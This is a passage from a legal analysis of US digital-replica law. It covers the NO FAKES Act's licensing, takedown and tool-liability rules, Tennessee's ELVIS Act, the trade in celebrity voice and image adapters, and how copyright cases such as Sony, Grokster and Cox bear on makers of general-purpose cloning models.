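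Congress has considered several versions of such a bill. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the latest version with 14 colleagues on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites a Politico report. One senator can block a bill when its supporters ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. The bill is still the best guide to what a federal publication rule might look like, because it is detailed.

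The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version that the committee sent to the full chamber, adds a condition to the usual definition of a digital replica. The person must either not have performed in the work, or have given a performance whose "fundamental character" was then materially altered. Remixes and remasters that the copyright owner has authorised do not count as replicas. A record company could therefore clean up an old recording without asking the singer, but would need her permission to generate a new song in her voice.

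Every human being, living or dead, would have the right. The bill classes it as property, but a living person could not sell it, and the committee added that creditors could not seize it in bankruptcy. Licences would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and could last at most ten years for an adult. A child's licence could last at most five years, would end at 18 and would need a court's approval. Union agreements that address replicas would be exempt from these limits.

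These rules would have changed the outcome in the older cases where an agent permanently waived a client's rights or a parent's consent bound a child for decades. But they have one large gap, because someone who made a replica under a valid licence could keep using it after the licence expired, as long as the use fit the licence's terms. An actor who signs a ten-year licence would regain control over new replicas when it ends, but perhaps not over a finished film or advertisement.

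The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to a maximum of 70 years, if they had made active, authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness during the previous two years. Reaching the maximum would take 12 renewals. The committee made renewal much easier by counting the commercial availability of an old recording or film as active use. Although the right itself does not depend on commercial value, the heirs of almost any singer whose albums remain on a streaming service could therefore keep renewing it, while a schoolteacher's family would usually lose it after ten years.

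#### Who would be liable

The bill prohibits making an unauthorised replica available to the public, whether or not for money. Making a replica and keeping it private does not violate the bill. A separate rule covers products built to copy particular people.

An ordinary publisher, such as an advertiser or a person posting a video, would be liable only if they actually knew the material was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. Someone other than an online service who learned the truth later would not be liable if they removed the replica as soon as feasible. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

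The minimum award is $5,000 per work against an individual and $25,000 against a company that is not an online service. The injured person could instead claim actual losses plus the publisher's profits, if that came to more. A winning claimant would also recover reasonable legal fees. The minimum and the fees matter most to private people, whose likenesses have little provable market value and who could rarely afford to sue for it. The minimum does less to deter somebody whose single video reaches ten million viewers, since it depends on the number of works, not the size of the audience.

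The bill handles coincidence less well. A publisher can escape liability for a "purely coincidental" resemblance only if the person has not achieved public recognition or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. A well-known broadcaster with a marketable voice could therefore object to a voice that resembled hers by pure chance. A publisher who first learned of the resemblance from her complaint could be liable for continuing to publish the voice.

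David Greene, a former host at the American radio network NPR, is suing Google in California over a voice in its NotebookLM software. The judge rejected Google's attempt to end the case at the outset (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Google has said that the voice came from an actor it paid. If that is true and the actor just happens to sound like Greene, a rule like the bill's could stop the actor from licensing a clone of his own voice. Oetken rejected the trademark claim in *Lovo* partly to avoid that kind of result. The bill would be fairer if publishers had a complete defence when they could prove that a resemblance was pure coincidence.

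#### Notice and takedown

Platforms get different treatment because they host far more material than they can check. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects them from liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The U.S. Senate bill classifies the replica right as intellectual property, so Section 230 would not apply, but the bill would separately protect platforms that respond to complaints.

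Suppose that a teacher finds a fake video of herself on a video-sharing site. The procedure would run as follows:

1. She sends the site a signed notice that identifies her and the video. She must state that she believes in good faith that the replica is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exclusions applies. An electronic signature is enough.
2. The site removes the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours.
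3. The site also removes matching copies that users upload after it has processed the notice. It recognises them by a digital fingerprint, a code that software computes from a file.
4. The person who posted the video may send a counter-notice explaining, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake. This needs a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary, along with contact details and consent to a lawsuit in federal court.
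5. The site may restore the video, but only after at least 14 days. If the teacher sues, it has to stay down.

The fingerprint duty offers limited protection. The strictest kind of fingerprint, a cryptographic hash, changes completely if a single pixel is altered, so a user can avoid a match by trimming the video or saving it in another format. The bill lets each platform choose its own method, and some methods tolerate small changes, but the chosen method must be effectively certain not to confuse different material. The duty doesn't cover copies already online before the notice, so the teacher would have to find and report each of them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is better on this point because its duty to look for identical copies also covers earlier uploads.

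A platform that broke the law despite a good-faith effort to follow these rules would owe at least $25,000 per work. One that made no such effort would owe $5,000 for each unauthorised display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. A popular video could reach that maximum within seconds, because it takes only 150 displays, copies or transmissions.

#### State law

The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, with broad exceptions. Any claim that existed under state law on 2 January 2025 would survive, as would state statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The California and Illinois statutes took effect one day before that date, so claims under them would survive. New York changed its law on deceased performers in December 2025, after the cutoff, so the bill might override those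 changes. A film producer would still have to check both federal and state law, which weakens the case for the bill as a single national standard.

### Free speech

The NO FAKES Act isn't limited to deception, although Blackburn defended it as protection against "deceptive deepfakes and digital impersonation" in a statement quoted by Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). A video clearly labelled as fake can still violate it. The sponsors can answer that a person may have good reason to object to a labelled replica too, as an actor would if a studio cast her replica in a film and said so in the credits. But a law needs a stronger justification when it also restricts speech that misleads nobody.

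The bill addresses this by exempting news and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant, along with commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works may include some fictional elements in their portrayal of a person, as long as they do not create a false impression of authentic footage. Fleeting uses are also exempt. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit material.

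The bill's exceptions notably omit pure fiction. A novelist can put the president in an invented story, and a director can hire a lookalike to play him. But a thriller that uses a realistic replica of a living politician is neither biography nor clearly commentary, so it may violate the bill unless a court finds that the First Amendment protects it.

Courts have no single test for that question. They have used at least four in earlier publicity cases.

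- **Transformative use.** In 2001 California's highest court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with his realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, because he had added little to their likenesses. Two years later it ruled for a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human worms.
- **Predominant purpose.** Missouri's highest court asked in 2003 whether a comic book had used the name of the hockey player Tony Twist mainly to express something or mainly to sell copies. It found the second.
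- **Relevance.** In a 1989 case over the film *Ginger and Fred*, a federal appeals court rejected Ginger Rogers's claim because the title was related to the film's content and was not a disguised advertisement.
- **Strict scrutiny.** In 2016 another federal appeals court considered a soldier's claim that *The Hurt Locker* had used his life story. It treated California's publicity law as a restriction on the content of speech, which a state can justify only with a compelling reason and a narrow rule. The soldier lost.

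The transformative test is a poor fit for replicas because it favors artists who distort a face, and a replica is by definition highly realistic. The same federal appeals court applied the test in 2013 to a video game that recreated a college quarterback, and the game's maker lost because it had put him in the setting where he was known. A court that looked only at the face might also rule against an original and serious film that used a replica. It would be more sensible for courts to consider the whole work, especially whether the replica replaces a performance that the person would normally be paid for. That was the injury in *Zacchini*, and it is the strongest reason for restricting honest, labelled replicas.

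A more practical objection is that the takedown procedure could lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and FIRE, two American groups that campaign for free expression, have opposed earlier versions of the bill partly for this reason. The latest text gives good grounds for their concern, because a platform may owe thousands of dollars for keeping an unlawful replica but faces no penalty under the bill for removing a lawful parody. A platform that reasonably believes a video is not a replica would owe only actual damages, but this limit does not apply if it reasonably believes the video is a parody.

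The person who posted the parody is also at a disadvantage. A public figure can complain with an electronic signature, but to have the video restored, the parodist has to visit a notary, reveal a name and address to the complainant and wait at least two weeks. A video about an election the following Tuesday would stay down until after the vote.

The rest of the bill does little to protect anonymity. A right holder can ask a court clerk to order a platform to identify an alleged violator. If the paperwork is properly completed, the clerk must issue the order, and no judge first considers whether the claim has merit. The right holder must swear to use the name only to protect rights under the bill, but a politician could still use this process to learn which employee is mocking him.

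The sponsors did include a serious penalty for abuse. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing falsehood. This should deter careless complaints from companies that send thousands of notices. It would help an amateur satirist much less, who would have to sue to collect.

Most of these problems come from the procedure rather than the right itself. Congress could drop the notary requirement, require a judge's approval before a platform identifies an anonymous speaker, and protect platforms that reasonably conclude that an exclusion applies. Case-by-case balancing, which the Copyright Office prefers, would help with the fiction problem but would leave film-makers less certain in advance about what is allowed.

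### What a publication rule misses

Blackburn also mentioned scammers, but the publication rule probably would not cover one of their most familiar methods. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice and phones the grandmother has not made anything available to the public. Prosecutors can charge the caller with fraud, but the grandson would have no claim under the bill for the use of his voice.

A rule that covers only publication also doesn't reach a student who makes explicit pictures of a classmate and keeps them on a laptop. The harm usually comes with distribution, and there are good reasons for the law to stay out of what people make in private, including drawings and jokes that use someone's likeness. But the classmate may reasonably feel wronged when she finds out, and under this rule she can do nothing until somebody shares the pictures. It is also unclear whether showing them to three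 friends counts as publication.

Anonymous publishers are a bigger problem in practice. A platform can hand over only the information it has, which may be a disposable email address. Even a correct name helps little if the publisher lives abroad or has no money. The actors in *Lovo* sued an identified American company with paying subscribers, and they may still recover almost nothing.

Even a perfect takedown comes after the harm has begun, because the person copied must first discover the replica and report it, and the platform must then act. By then, viewers may have saved it or sent it to others in private messages. The fingerprint duty stops only repeat uploads of the same material. Anyone with a voice-cloning model and a few seconds of the person's speech can generate a different clip with the same message, and the person must then send a new notice.

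## Liability for tools made to copy identified people

A 2024 Tennessee law regulates the copy of a person as well as the tool that makes it, and the NO FAKES Act would do the same nationally. Both target models, adapters or services made or marketed mainly to reproduce identified people without permission.

### The trade in adapters

Tools made to copy identified people are easy to find. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Internet Institute, used public metadata, such as names, tags and download figures, from model-sharing sites. It identified almost 35,000 downloadable image models of real people, mostly on Civitai, a site for hobbyists. Users had downloaded all these models just under 15 million times in total since November 2022. Many were LoRA adapters, which a user could train in 15 minutes from as few as 20 pictures.

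The researchers examined more than 2,000 of the models in detail, and 96% depicted women. Some of the women were celebrities, but others were Instagram users without a large following. The metadata often suggested that the uploader meant the model for sexual images, although the sites' terms ostensibly banned them. The study did not cover voices, and download counts don't show how many images anyone made. The study probably still understates the trade in image models, since it could count only those shared openly.

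Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, mainly because payment companies insisted on it. By then, users had saved many of the files. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, often under names that did not mention the person. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, but did not ban all models of real people. Civitai's ban therefore made the files harder to find but did not remove them from circulation.

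### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, contains the first American rule on such tools. The rule appears alongside the state's rule on publishing a voice or likeness, and a claimant must meet several requirements.

- **"Algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device".** This list is broad enough for a website, a full set of weights or an adapter. An adapter produces nothing without its base model, but it is hard to see why it would not count as "other technology".
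- **"Distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available".** The publication rule requires that the material reach the public. The tool rule does not, so sending an adapter to one friend could be enough. Training one and keeping it is not.
- **"Primary purpose or function".** A tool's purpose is what somebody made it for, and its function is what it does. These can differ. A researcher might train an adapter to study vocal technique, but if all it does is sing like one artist, its function still satisfies the rule.
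- **"A particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness".** The individual has to be identifiable, but the supplier doesn't have to name them. A clone sold under an invented name, as Lovo allegedly sold Paul Lehrman's voice, could qualify. The Act's definition of "voice" expressly includes a simulation.

The word "primary" will probably cause the most litigation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers its meaning an open question. Another firm, Proskauer, expects some litigants to judge a tool's purpose by what its developer advertises, and others to argue that a purpose is primary only if the tool exclusively and intentionally helps people break the law. The second reading seems wrong, because "primary" ordinarily means main, and a tool can have a main purpose alongside minor ones.

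The knowledge requirement is badly drafted. A supplier must know that the person copied had not authorised the distribution of the "photograph, voice, or likeness", which refers to the copies rather than the tool. When somebody uploads a new adapter, there may be no copies yet, so the uploader could claim to know nothing about what other people would later publish. A court would probably avoid that result by asking whether the uploader knew that the person had not given permission for copies of their voice or likeness.

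Even this reading leaves a gap. Suppose a singer lets her fans publish songs in her cloned voice, but licenses only one company to offer the cloning tool. A rival that supplies its own clone without permission could point out that she had authorised distribution of the voice. Tennessee could fix this by requiring that the supplier knew the singer had not authorised the tool.

The Act's exceptions have a similar problem. They cover news, satire, parody and some other uses of a likeness, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them, but someone who supplies an adapter for political satire may not be using the politician's likeness in the sense the exceptions require.

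Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* describes the law as creating a novel form of secondary liability, or responsibility for somebody else's wrong. The tool rule is stricter than that, because the supplier can be liable even if no user publishes anything. The artist can sue, and so can a record company that has an exclusive contract with the artist. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), notes that a knowing user of an unauthorised voice replica may owe triple damages, plus legal fees if the person copied served in the armed forces. It is less clear that somebody who only supplies a tool "uses" a replica in this sense.

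#### The first cases

No court appears to have interpreted the tool rule yet. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate brought what American Songwriter called the first major case under the Act, but it concerns a human singer. Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, an agency working for Coca-Cola hired a Cash tribute performer to make an advertisement sound as close as possible to the dead singer. Coca-Cola admits that the voice is not Cash's but denies using a "sound-alike", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. The case resembles *Midler* and may clarify what counts as a protected voice, but it won't show when a tool is unlawful.

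On 6 November 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno, a company whose software generates songs, in a federal court in California. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that they submitted nearly 50 recordings that they say infringe their rights, including songs in a voice "readily identifiable" as Presley's. They also accuse Suno of infringing copyright in 859 works. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT-6, lists the act's rule on tools among the provisions that the plaintiffs invoke.

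That part of the claim looks weak. Suno generates songs in many styles, and people have many reasons to use it that have nothing to do with Presley. Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that the company told the *ABA Journal* it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and works with other firms to screen uploaded audio. The recordings may show that those safeguards fail, but the fact that a tool can sometimes sound like Presley does not make that its primary function. The plaintiffs' other claims do not depend on this point.

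### The NO FAKES product clause

The NO FAKES Act, which McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, reports that the committee approved unanimously, takes more care over what makes a tool unlawful. Under the U.S. Senate bill, nobody may make a product or service available to the public if it meets any one of three tests:

1. **Design.** Its maker primarily designed it to produce replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people without authorisation.
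2. **Other uses.** It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from producing such replicas.
3. **Marketing.** The supplier promotes it as designed to produce such replicas, or knows that somebody working with the supplier is doing so.

The design test depends mostly on what the maker set out to build. The other-uses test can apply to a maker who hides that intention, because it depends on what the product is good for. The marketing test can apply even to a product with many lawful uses. If a company sells an ordinary voice generator with the slogan "Sing as Bette Midler", it can't defend itself by showing that most customers use it to narrate audiobooks.

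#### The copyright model

Congress took this structure from the 1998 law on digital locks, now in section 1201(a)(2) of the copyright statute. That law bans trafficking in devices that break the technical measures controlling access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. It uses almost the same tests of design, other commercial use and marketing.

The copyright rule covers manufacturing, while the NO FAKES clause applies only once somebody offers the product to the public. The copyright rule also covers a "component, or part thereof". In a 2004 case against 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, a federal court in California relied on the fact that part of the program existed only to break the encryption, so the program's other features did not protect the company from liability. The NO FAKES clause mentions only a "product or service", so a supplier might pass the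 design and other-uses tests by bundling an unlawful feature with enough lawful ones.

Both rules can leave lawful users with no legal supplier for the tool they need. The Librarian of Congress can exempt certain people, such as film teachers, from the separate ban on breaking a digital lock, but those exemptions don't let anyone sell them a tool for doing it. Similarly, a satirist could have the right to publish a replica of a president even though nobody may supply the adapter for making it.

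The NO FAKES clause may not cover a tool designed only for lawful parody. The clause applies to replicas made without the authorisation of the individual, the right holder "or the law", and on the natural reading the law authorises the replicas such a tool makes. But a claimant could argue that the clause applies if any one of the three authorisations is missing. Congress should settle the point in favour of the satirist, since a right to publish parody is of little use to someone who cannot get the tools to make it.

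In 2001 a federal appeals court rejected a free speech challenge to an order against the magazine *2600*, which had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The court accepted that computer code can be speech, but held that Congress could restrict this program because of what it did rather than what it expressed. An adapter seems to have an even weaker claim to protection, because people can read source code and learn from it, while the numbers in an adapter mean little to a human reader. But a court could treat a likeness rule as a restriction on content and demand a stronger justification, because the rule applies only to tools that depict particular people, whereas a DVD lock protects a film whatever its subject.

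#### The "personalized cloning service"

The No AI FRAUD Act, a January 2024 House bill sponsored by the Republican María Elvira Salazar and the Democrat Madeleine Dean, was closer to Tennessee's approach. It would have banned the unauthorised supply of a "personalized cloning service", defined as a technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce replicas of "particular, identified individuals". The bill never became law.

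| | ELVIS Act | No AI FRAUD Act | NO FAKES Act | Copyright rule on digital locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What makes the tool unlawful** | Primary purpose or function | Primary purpose or function | Design, lack of other commercial use, or marketing | Design, lack of other commercial use, or marketing |
| **Whom it must copy** | A particular, identifiable individual | Particular, identified individuals | Specifically identified individual or individuals | Not applicable |
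| **What the supplier must know** | That distributing the likeness was not authorised | Nothing specific about the tool | That the product is of the prohibited kind | Nothing, except about marketing by somebody else |
| **Fixed damages** | None | $50,000 per violation | $5,000 to $750,000 per product or service | $200 to $2,500 per device or act |
| **Status** | In force since July 2024 | Never passed | Awaiting a Senate vote | In force |

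#### "Specifically identified"

The NO FAKES bill doesn't define "specifically identified". An adapter that carries a singer's name plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one trained on her recordings and labelled "country voice 7" does. Its maker knew whom it copied, which should satisfy the design test, but the product itself doesn't identify anyone. A defendant would argue that "specifically identified" requires more than "readily identifiable", the term the bill uses in its definition of a replica.

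The better reading is that a maker identifies a person by choosing whose voice to copy, whatever the product is called. Otherwise a supplier could avoid the rule by changing a label, as uploaders did when they moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face. On this reading, the word "specifically" still excludes tools that copy any voice a user supplies, because their makers do not choose whose voices users will copy.

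#### Knowledge and damages

An ordinary supplier is liable only if they actually know that the product is of the prohibited kind or deliberately avoid finding out. This requirement avoids Tennessee's confusion between tools and copies. The person who trains an adapter will nearly always know whom it copies and whether that person agreed, but a shop that sells several hundred adapters as a package may not.

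The bill calculates damages as it does for publishing a replica, except that the minimums of $5,000 against an individual and $25,000 against a company apply per product instead of per work. An online service that made no good-faith effort to follow the bill's procedures owes at least $750,000 per product. A court may add punitive damages for wilful violations.

The fixed amounts don't depend on how many people download the tool. A hobbyist whose free adapter gets 10,000 downloads owes the same $5,000 as one whose adapter gets ten. This protects hobbyists from ruinous awards, but it gives the person copied little compensation for a popular tool, especially if nobody made a profit from it. An award that rose with the number of downloads, up to a limit, would match the harm better.

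### Removing the file itself

The bill's takedown procedure applies to tools as well as replicas. A valid notice may identify a prohibited product, and the site must then remove it as soon as feasible to keep its protection from liability. If a singer found an adapter for her voice on Hugging Face, she could have it removed without waiting for someone to publish a song made with it.

This is potentially the most useful part of the clause. One adapter can produce any number of songs, each of which would otherwise need its own notice. But the drafters wrote the procedure for replicas and did not fully adapt it to tools:

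- The duty to block matching uploads covers only works that contain a replica. If somebody uploads the same adapter again an hour later, the singer has to send another notice.
- An uploader who wants the file restored can truthfully state that an adapter "is not a digital replica", which answers a question that nobody asked.
- The specific penalty for false notices covers a lie about whether something is an unauthorised replica. It does not mention a lie about whether a model is a purpose-built tool.
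- The reduced damages for a site that reasonably believes something is not a replica have no equivalent for a site that reasonably believes a model is lawful.

The last two gaps could hurt developers of ordinary models. Someone might file a complaint calling a general voice model a cloning tool because a demonstration clip sounded like a celebrity. Under the bill, the site hosting the model would risk at least $25,000 by keeping it and nothing by removing it. Congress could reduce this risk by extending the penalty and the reasonable-belief rule to tools. It could also require sites to block exact copies of an adapter they have already removed. Identical files are easy to match, but an uploader could avoid a match by changing a few weights.

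Sites that exist mainly to distribute prohibited tools do not count as online services, so they cannot avoid liability by following the takedown procedure. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* limited this exclusion to sites that predominantly offered products uploaded by users. The 2026 bill drops that condition, so the exclusion also covers a company that publishes its own collection. Civitai would probably have kept its protection even before its ban, since it also hosted many models of styles, objects and fictional characters.

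The exclusion could reduce the damages that the worst sites owe. An online service that makes no effort to comply owes $750,000 per product, but an excluded site counts as a company that is not an online service, for which the fixed award is $25,000. The claimant would have to prove greater losses or profits, or win punitive damages, to recover more. Congress presumably did not intend this, and it could correct it by applying the $750,000 figure to excluded sites too.

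#### State laws that would survive

The bill would preserve any state claim that existed on 2 January 2025 over supplying a product "capable of producing 1 or more digital replicas". Tennessee's rule took effect six months before that date, so it would survive. A supplier could then act lawfully under the federal tests but still be liable in Tennessee.

"Capable" is much broader than "primarily designed" and describes nearly every modern image or voice generator. It does not make these products unlawful, because it only identifies which existing state claims Congress would leave in place. But it would still let courts develop older judge-made law against suppliers, which would weaken the certainty that the federal tests are supposed to give developers.

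The bill's effect on state tool laws passed after the cutoff is less clear. It overrides state claims about replicas "in an expressive work", and an adapter is not obviously one. But Congress would have little reason to preserve the older tool laws unless it thought the bill might otherwise override them.

### Reaching tools through older law

People can sometimes bring a claim against the maker of a tool even where no law specifically covers such tools. Kyland Young, a contestant on the television show *Big Brother*, sued NeoCortext in 2023 over its Reface app, which lets users put their own faces onto pictures of celebrities. The app's searchable catalogue included pictures of Young. The free version watermarked the results, which Young argued made them advertisements for the paid version.

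NeoCortext asked a federal court in California to dismiss Young's case, arguing that copyright law displaced his claim and that the face swap transformed his image enough to qualify for First Amendment protection. In September 2023 Judge Wesley Hsu refused, so Young could pursue his claim under the state's publicity statute.

The app replaced Young's face with the user's, so it did not make a digital replica of him. The case matters because he complained about the company's own use of his name and picture to sell a tool. A business that advertises hundreds of celebrity voices by name faces the same argument, whatever its customers do with the voices. The argument is less useful against a hobbyist who gives an adapter away and sells nothing.

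Indian courts have gone further, although India has no publicity statute. In July 2024 Justice R. I. Chagla of the Bombay High Court considered a claim by the singer Arijit Singh against companies whose tools could turn text or another person's speech into his voice. Chagla concluded that offering a tool for converting any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights, and he ordered the companies to stop. In September 2025 Justice Arif Doctor applied the same reasoning in a case the singer Asha Bhosle brought against defendants including the American company Mayk.

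Neither order depends on whether copying the singer was the tool's primary purpose. This makes relief quicker and suits a service that lists Singh by name. Taken literally, though, the same principle could cover a general-purpose tool that someone used on Singh's recordings. Both orders were interim, issued before a full trial, so later courts may narrow the principle.

### One singer and 500 celebrities

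Suppose a fan trains an adapter on a living singer's recordings without asking her, gives it her name and uploads it to a sharing site. This is the easiest case for all the American rules. The adapter's primary function is to produce a particular person's voice, so the ELVIS Act should apply if the court reads the knowledge requirement sensibly. The adapter also meets all three NO FAKES tests, because the fan designed it to copy her, it has no other significant commercial use, and the listing advertises it as her voice. The fan would owe at least $5,000, and the site would have to remove the file after a valid notice.

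The fan could make the singer's case harder by merging the adapter into a large model and uploading the result. The merged file can do everything the original model could and also imitate her. If the fan advertises it as her voice, the marketing test still applies. If the fan calls it "improved vocals", she would need evidence of why the fan made it, such as training records or messages to other users.

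Suppose a company offers 500 unlicensed celebrity voices by subscription. In 2024 Britain's record-industry association threatened to sue a similar business, Jammable, formerly Voicify, which offered thousands of voice models. The NO FAKES tests easily cover the 500-voice service because they apply to an "individual or individuals". The ELVIS Act refers to one "particular" individual, so the company could argue that copying any single celebrity's voice is not the service's primary purpose, though a court could treat each voice as a separate tool.

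That answer works best if the company keeps 500 adapters. But it might run one ordinary voice model and store a short numerical summary of each celebrity's voice. At the size ZONOS3-Mini uses, each summary would take up 768 bytes, and all 500 would take up 384 kilobytes. A court would have to decide whether one person's summary is a "tool or other technology", or look at the menu as a whole. The choice of design should not matter, since the customer picks a celebrity from a list either way.

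The damages also depend on whether each voice counts as a separate product. If each of the 500 celebrities sued under the NO FAKES Act, the company could owe each of them $25,000, or $12.5 million in total. But one record label might have the right to sue for 40 of the singers. The label could recover $1 million if each voice is a product, and perhaps only $25,000 if the whole catalogue is one service.

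A partly licensed catalogue would be harder still. If 450 of the celebrities had agreed and 50 had not, the company could argue that it designed the service primarily for authorised voices and that the service had plenty of commercial value without the others. The 50 could still rely on the marketing test if the company advertised their names, but they should not have to. Congress could solve this by borrowing the copyright rule's phrase "component, or part thereof", so that each voice in the catalogue would have to be lawful on its own.

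## Responsibility for general-purpose models that can copy anyone

A voice cloner that works on any short recording is not designed to copy a particular person, and neither is a video model that can reproduce a film star's likeness. Yet these products let users copy far more people than any adapter does. American law rarely holds a supplier liable just because customers can misuse a product, and the NO FAKES Act would follow that approach. The European Union and Minnesota have gone further, but only for sexual images of real people.

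### The safe harbour for capable products

Subsection (d)(1)(A) of the U.S. Senate bill protects the makers of general-purpose models. Supplying a product or service would not make anyone "directly or secondarily liable" under the bill for a published replica, unless it was one of the purpose-built tools that the bill prohibits. If a man cloned his neighbour's voice with a general-purpose model and posted the result, she could sue him under the bill, but not the company whose software he used.

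Most safe harbours come with conditions. A video site, for example, keeps its protection under the bill only if it removes replicas after a valid complaint. The developer of a general-purpose model would face no conditions. It would stay protected even if it ignored complaints, made no attempt to block misuse, and knew that thousands of customers were copying people without permission.

The safe harbour covers only the supply of a product, so a company that put an unauthorised replica in its own launch video could still be liable as a publisher. A hosted generator is a harder case, because it sends each finished clip to the customer who ordered it. A claimant might call that publication, since anyone can become a customer, but Congress presumably wrote the safe harbour to defeat this kind of argument. The safe harbour also applies only to claims under the bill, so developers would still face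 the older state claims that the bill preserves.

ZONOS3-Mini, an open voice model that can clone a speaker from a short clip, would probably qualify for the bill's safe harbour. Copying voices is one of its main functions, but the bill prohibits tools designed to copy "specifically identified" people, and the model's user chooses whom to copy. A claimant could argue that every target is specifically identified once a user uploads the clip. If a court agreed, a voice-cloning tool with few consenting customers could fail the bill's test for products with little other commercial use. A court should reject that reading because it would leave the safe harbour with little to protect.

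Unlike the voice cloner, a video model that responds to famous names has learned something about each star during training, but this difference doesn't matter under the bill. A video model has many uses besides copying people, so its developer's main risk comes from marketing. An advertisement inviting customers to put a named star in their own films could make an otherwise lawful product prohibited.

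A company could avoid even that risk by naming nobody. If it sold a voice cloner with the slogan "Copy anyone, no permission needed", it would be openly encouraging people to violate the bill. But the slogan doesn't identify a particular person, so the marketing test probably wouldn't apply, and the company could claim the safe harbour. The neighbour might argue that she was suing over the encouragement, not the supply of the product, but the bill's text provides little support for that argument. Copyright law would be harsher on the company.

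### From the Betamax to Cox

Film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because people used it to copy television programmes. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Although Sony knew that some customers would infringe copyright, the majority held that a company may sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". It borrowed this rule from patent law, where it protects sellers of ordinary goods. Most Betamax owners recorded programmes to watch them later, which the majority considered fair use. Some copyright owners did not mind the copying, including Fred Rogers, the host of a popular children's programme.

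The companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) gave away file-sharing software. The studios' evidence suggested that about 90% of the available files were copyrighted, but the software also had lawful uses, and the lower courts ruled for the companies because of *Sony*. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". As evidence of this intent, the Court noted that the companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service notorious for infringement. It also noted that they earned more from advertising as use grew and had not tried to filter out infringing files, but it added that a failure to filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent.

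*Cox v. Sony Music*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned an internet provider. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that over two years Cox received at least 163,148 notices that its subscribers were infringing copyright, and terminated 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement, because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

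All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as in *Grokster*.
- **A tailored service.** The provider sold something with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, which is the kind of product that *Sony* does not protect.

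Cox had done neither. It had warned and suspended some customers, and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it did not amount to intent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected this narrow rule. She would have kept other forms of secondary liability, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. She warned that internet providers "no longer face any realistic possibility of secondary liability" for copyright infringement, whatever they know about their customers.

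The NO FAKES tests for prohibited tools look much like Thomas's two routes to liability, except that they require a specifically identified person. A company that sold software with the slogan "Copy any film, no permission needed" would risk a finding of inducement. Congress could align the bill with Thomas's approach by withholding the safe harbour from anyone who deliberately encourages unauthorised replicas, whether or not they identify a particular person to copy.

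*Cox* may protect hosted generators less than its language suggests. An internet provider carries data between other people's computers, while a hosted generator makes the copy on its own machines, after a request that often names the person. Morrison Foerster expects more attention to direct liability, which the decision did not affect. Vicarious liability, another copyright doctrine, can apply to a company that can control an infringement and profits directly from it. The appeals court rejected the vicarious claim against Cox, and the Supreme Court did not review it. A service that charges for each clip and can refuse any request is more exposed to such a claim than Cox was. A developer that has published its model's weights can no longer refuse requests, so it would be less exposed, even though models released this way are the hardest to police.

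#### Why state courts could decide differently

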